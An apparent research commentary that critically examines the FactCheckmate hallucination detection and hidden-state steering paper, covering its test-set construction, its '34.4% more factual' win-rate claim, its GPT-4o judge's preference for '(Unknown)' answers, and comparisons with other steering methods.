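Alnuhait and colleagues also trained detectors on several datasets, or several models, at once. When the test questions and models resemble those in the training data, the results don't show whether a detector relies on the model's knowledge or only on the question. Tests on a dataset or model that the detector wasn't trained on are more informative in principle.

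On MedMCQA, a detector that hadn't trained on that dataset scored 58.8%, compared with 67.6% to 79.3% for detectors that had. If the test used the same 300 questions as the main comparison, the sampling error is about six points, so the result is probably above chance but not by much. Some of the detector's advantage over guessing carries over to medical questions, but most does not, as one would expect if much of it came from cues specific to the training data.

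The detector performed at chance on unseen models, but this doesn't prove that it reads a model's own knowledge. Each language model develops its own coordinate system in training, so the hundredth number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the hundredth number in another's. A detector that detected only question difficulty would fail in the same way, because the second model would represent difficulty along a different direction.

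There are two better ways to run this test. A researcher could learn a mapping from one model's hidden states to the other's and then apply the detector. They could also give both models the same text and use one model's hidden states to predict the other's errors, which doesn't require the hidden states to share a coordinate system.

Mrykhin and Malykh tested detectors built on one model on answers written by another. Each detector generally worked best on answers from its own model, but the best detector for any given model's answers was typically the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B. These detectors judged generated answers, so the Qwen3-32B detector may have done best because a larger model is better at recognizing false answers. A test that stopped at the end of the question would be much more useful here. The same result in that test would strongly support the view that detectors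 read the question rather than the answering model's knowledge.

### Which questions are in the shared test set

The choice of test questions may matter more than any of these experiments. Alnuhait and colleagues don't explain how they chose the questions that all the models share. They probably kept only the questions that every model got right or every model got wrong, though the evidence for this is indirect.

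In the first version, Mistral-7B's behaviour left too few shared MMLU questions. This suggests that the models' labels had to agree on each shared question. Any model can attempt any question, so Mistral's behaviour would not have mattered if the models only had to answer the same ones. The evidence isn't decisive, because Mistral's behaviour could also have mattered if Alnuhait and colleagues first balanced right and wrong answers separately for each model and then kept the questions that appeared in every balanced set.

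The failed test on unseen models provides another. Nearly all the scores were either 48.4% or 51.5%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. A detector that gives every question the same verdict would produce these scores on a test set where 48.4% of the labels are of one kind. If the models had different labels, the split would normally vary from model to model, and so would the scores. The repeated values suggest that the labels were the same across models.

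One result suggests that agreement between models did not make the shared questions much easier. The 1,362-question breakdown for Llama3.1-8B on MedMCQA implies 76.1% accuracy on balanced data, almost the same as the 76.2% on the shared test set. However, the larger set might have gone through the same filter.

If the labels do agree, every question is one that all the models get right or all get wrong, so a classifier that looked only at the question could score 100%. The detectors might still use information about the model, but the main comparison couldn't show whether they do.

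It would be far more informative to do the opposite and select questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. Each model's detector would then predict whether its model answers each question correctly. If the detectors respond only to general difficulty, they will make the same prediction for both models and be right about exactly one, so their combined accuracy will be 50%. Reliably higher accuracy would require information that differs between the models. The test would also need to balance the two models' successes within each topic, since a detector could otherwise score above 50% by learning that one model is better at science and the other at history. Alnuhait and colleagues already needed each model's answers and hidden states to train its detector, so this test would require little new data.

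## Whether the intervention makes answers more factual

FactCheckmate changes a hidden state only when its detector gives a question a score of 0.3 or less, where a low score means a predicted error. Alnuhait and colleagues conclude that this makes answers more factual. Their evaluation shows only that a language model used as a judge usually preferred the answers produced with the intervention. That preference could come from corrected answers or from answers in which the model said it didn't know.

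### How the intervention works

A network with three layers takes h_N, the hidden state of the question's last token at a chosen layer, and computes a vector g(h_N) of the same length. FactCheckmate adds this vector to the hidden state:

h̃_N = h_N + g(h_N)

FactCheckmate edits the hidden state only once, but the edit can affect later tokens as well as the first, because the model stores some of what it computes at each position and reuses it at every later step. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguishes this from editing the hidden state at every step and notes that a single edit persists only if it affects those stored values.

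To train the network, Alnuhait and colleagues give each question a target state, h*. If the model answered correctly, the target is h_N itself, so the right change is no change. If it answered wrongly, they run the model on the question followed by the correct answer and use the last hidden state as the target. Training minimises the squared distance between the changed state and the target:

‖h_N + g(h_N) − h*‖²

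For wrongly answered questions, the network's training target is a hidden state from after an answer, but FactCheckmate applies the network before the model answers. This target is strange because the hidden states at those two points should lead to different words. At the end of "What is the capital of Australia?", the next word should be "Canberra", while after "Canberra" it should be whatever follows an answer, such as a full stop. A network that hit its target exactly might make the model skip the answer. A partial move towards the target could still help, but the training doesn't test which word the model writes next.

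The squared error also limits what the network can learn. When several targets are possible for the same input, the output with the lowest expected error is their average. If e(h) is the chance that the model answers wrongly when its hidden state is h, the ideal network computes

g(h) = e(h) × (m(h) − h)

where m(h) is the average target among the wrongly answered questions with that hidden state. So the change should shrink when the model is likely to be right, even without a separate detector. But if a model never learned Thabo Mbeki's birth year, its hidden state doesn't single out 1942, and m(h) is a blend of the states that follow many different years. Training on other questions can't supply the missing fact. At best, the intervention helps a model produce a fact that it has learned but would otherwise have got wrong.

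Alnuhait and colleagues also tried a random variant, which replaces g(h_N) with

a(h_N) + ε ⊙ s(h_N)

Here a and s are the outputs of two networks that share their first two layers, ε is a vector of random numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. FactCheckmate draws 1, 10, 20 or 30 versions of the change, applies each to the hidden state, and keeps the result that the detector rates most likely to lead to a right answer.

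The training works against this idea, because random variation adds the sum of the squared entries of s to the expected error. The easiest way to reduce the error is therefore to shrink s towards zero, which makes all 30 versions nearly the same. Selection may also fail, because the detector that scores the versions learned from hidden states that the model produced without intervention. An altered state may get a high score without leading to a better answer, and drawing more versions makes such a state more likely to turn up.

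### What "34.4% more factual" means

The June 2025 version tests the intervention on NQ-open and MedMCQA. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared two answers from the same language model, one with the intervention and one without. GPT-4o chose the fixed variant's answer on at least 60% of questions for every language model.

The 34.4% is the average gap between the win rates with and without the intervention. If 5% of comparisons were ties, for instance, answers with the intervention would win 64.7% of comparisons and lose 30.3%. The abstract's wording, "34.4% more factual", is easy to misread as a 34.4-point rise in accuracy or 34.4% more correct answers, and Alnuhait and colleagues kept it in the published version.

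The gap also seems to describe only the questions that the detector flagged. The models always chose their most probable token, so an unflagged question would get the same answer with and without the intervention and count as a tie. In the first version, Alnuhait and colleagues write that the unmodified models' win rates were "as low as 34%". If that refers to the fixed variant, ties made up at most 6% of the comparisons, so at most 6% of the compared questions could have been unflagged. The effect across all questions would then be smaller, in proportion to the share that the detector flags.

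These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 34.4%. Each model has at least 60% of wins on one side and at least 34% on the other, so no gap could exceed 32 points. The 34.4% doesn't work as a relative difference either, since a 60–40 split is already a relative difference of 50%. The average may include the random variants. The same 34.4% also appears in the paper's first version, which reported the intervention only on NQ-open. Adding a second dataset would normally change the average at least slightly, so the figure may not have been recalculated.

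The small number of ties is harder to explain. GPT-4o could reply that both answers were correct or that neither was, and "neither" should be common on questions that a model is likely to get wrong. If GPT-4o's verdicts were all accurate, exactly one answer would have been correct on about 94% of the questions, and the intervention would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on at least a third of them. More likely, GPT-4o often chose between two wrong answers, or between a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance.

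A count of exact matches would have helped to settle whether the intervention makes answers more factual. Alnuhait and colleagues didn't use exact match to evaluate the intervention because it misses partial corrections, where the new answer is better than the old one but still differs from the reference. That is a reasonable argument against using it alone. But they had already used it to label hallucinations, and it is equally strict with and without the intervention. The comparison would have shown how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong, which a win rate cannot show.

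### How the judge treats "(Unknown)"

The instructions describe GPT-4o as an expert evaluator with access to Google Search, but that description doesn't give it access. Unless Alnuhait and colleagues also connected it to a search engine, it relied on what it learned in training. The sample input contains a question about who played the first game of the 2018 World Cup and two answers, "Russia vs Saudi Arabia" and "Brazil vs Germany", but no reference answer. GPT-4o can probably judge this one correctly, but it would be much less reliable on obscure facts, which are also the ones smaller models tend to get wrong.

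To check the judge, the authors rated answers themselves and compared their verdicts with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.6:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the verdicts split roughly 60–34–6, chance agreement is about 48%, and a kappa of 0.6 corresponds to agreement on about 79% of questions. This is respectable, but GPT-4o and the authors would still disagree on about one question in five. These disagreements would matter more if GPT-4o tended to favour one kind of answer than if they were random, and its instructions told it to "favor the response that shows uncertainty if the other response is incorrect".

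The paper's examples include the answer "(Unknown)", which beats a wrong name or date under this rule even though it contains no fact. The rule is a poor test of whether a model has become more factual, because a method can win without correcting any errors. It is sensible for some purposes, since an admission of ignorance is often better for a user than a confident error.

A program that replaced every flagged answer with "(Unknown)" could win most comparisons without changing any hidden state. In the breakdown for Llama3.1-8B on MedMCQA, the detector flagged 681 questions, and the model answered 672 of them wrong. If GPT-4o followed its instructions and agreed with those labels, the program would win on 672 questions, or 98.7% of those flagged, far above the 60% that Alnuhait and colleagues report as the minimum for their fixed variant. A convincing test of the intervention therefore has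 to count corrected answers separately from withheld ones.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) counts wrong and correct answers separately. It compares training models to check their own answers with several other methods, including one that withholds an answer when repeated attempts disagree. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the withholding method cut wrong answers from 14.8% to 2.1% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers from 79.9% to 58.4%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a single win rate would not show this tradeoff.

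Another problem is that the questions were selected because the model was likely to get them wrong. Changing a wrong answer can't make it less correct, so even a random disturbance can do little harm and might occasionally help. Huang recommends comparing a steering method with random changes of the same size. This control would be particularly useful for FactCheckmate because it would show whether the trained network does better than random changes.

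### Harm and time cost

Alnuhait and colleagues also checked how the intervention affects answers that would have been right without it. It made two of the nine answers they checked worse. These may be the same nine right answers that the detector wrongly flagged in the MedMCQA breakdown for Llama3.1-8B. If so, the intervention damaged only 2 of the model's 185 right answers, mostly because the detector flagged so few of them.

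The observed rate of harm is 22%, but with only nine cases, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 60%. The intervention would also harm more answers if the detector raised more false alarms, as it might for a model that is usually right.

FactCheckmate adds little time. The average increase of 3.16 seconds given in the first version's abstract is for a whole run of 400 prompts, which took about 260 seconds without FactCheckmate. The increase is therefore about 1.2%, or 8 milliseconds per prompt. Methods that generate several answers and compare them take much longer, so FactCheckmate would be attractive even if it corrected only a modest share of errors.

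### Comparison with other steering methods

Steering means changing a model's hidden states to influence its output. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which uses probes to find the attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention mechanism) that best distinguish true from false statements. It then adds a fixed vector to the output of those heads as the model writes. FactCheckmate instead uses a vector that depends on the question.

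FactCheckmate's selectiveness could also be an advantage. Huang reports that Li and colleagues' method raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But the method also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its average error (cross-entropy) from 2.16 to 2.41. FactCheckmate should avoid most of this side effect because it acts only on flagged questions.

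Some evidence also suggests that Li and colleagues' method works beyond TruthfulQA. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) tested it with LLaMA2-7B-Chat on multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions, where the score rose from 49.5 to 56.5, and TriviaQA, where it rose from 61.2 to 66.5. These are solid gains from a fixed vector. However, the score measures how much probability the model gives to the correct options it is shown, and recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one from memory.

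In the first version of FactCheckmate, Alnuhait and colleagues compared their intervention with a 2024 steering method by Duan and colleagues. That method uses principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, to decide how to change the hidden states, and it applies the change at every step of the answer. It had a lower win rate than FactCheckmate for most models, but the June 2025 version no longer includes the comparison.

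Alnuhait and colleagues now argue that methods which act during generation, such as DoLa, are not comparable because FactCheckmate acts before generation starts. DoLa compares the model's final prediction for each token with a prediction from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. This difference in timing justifies reporting speed separately, but it is a weak reason to leave out the comparison, since both methods start with the same question and end with a checkable answer. Alnuhait and colleagues had also made such a comparison with Duan and colleagues' method.

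DoLa wouldn't necessarily have been a strong competitor. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested it along with two other steering methods and found all three "extremely brittle across models and tasks". One score also isn't enough to judge whether DoLa makes answers more factual. According to Huang, it raised the share of LLaMA-33B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, but only because far more answers were informative. The share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

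The experiment closest to FactCheckmate's had a much worse result, correcting no errors in any of the seven models tested. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. They changed one hidden state just before the first token of the answer, adding or subtracting a fixed vector at three strengths. The vector was the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers. They scored the results by exact match, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles.

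Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction might correlate with errors without helping to cause them, or a fixed change to one layer at one position might be too crude. If the second is right, FactCheckmate's trained network could still make answers more factual, because it can compute a different change for each question.

The result itself may also be unreliable. Roy and colleagues report that the correction rate stayed at 0% when the models chose their words partly at random. With that randomness, rerunning a model should correct a few wrong answers even if the steering does nothing. A rate of exactly zero in every model suggests that the experiment was faulty or that the steering badly disrupted the answers. The result is therefore weak evidence that steering before an answer can't work.

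*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports more believable results, though for a different task. Its probes separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's own output caught 65 hazards and missed 79. One steering method corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses, so the number of hazards caught rose from 65 to 80 out of 144. Another method changed none of the verdicts. Even the method that helped left 76% of the original misses uncorrected, although the hidden states held nearly all the information needed to correct them.
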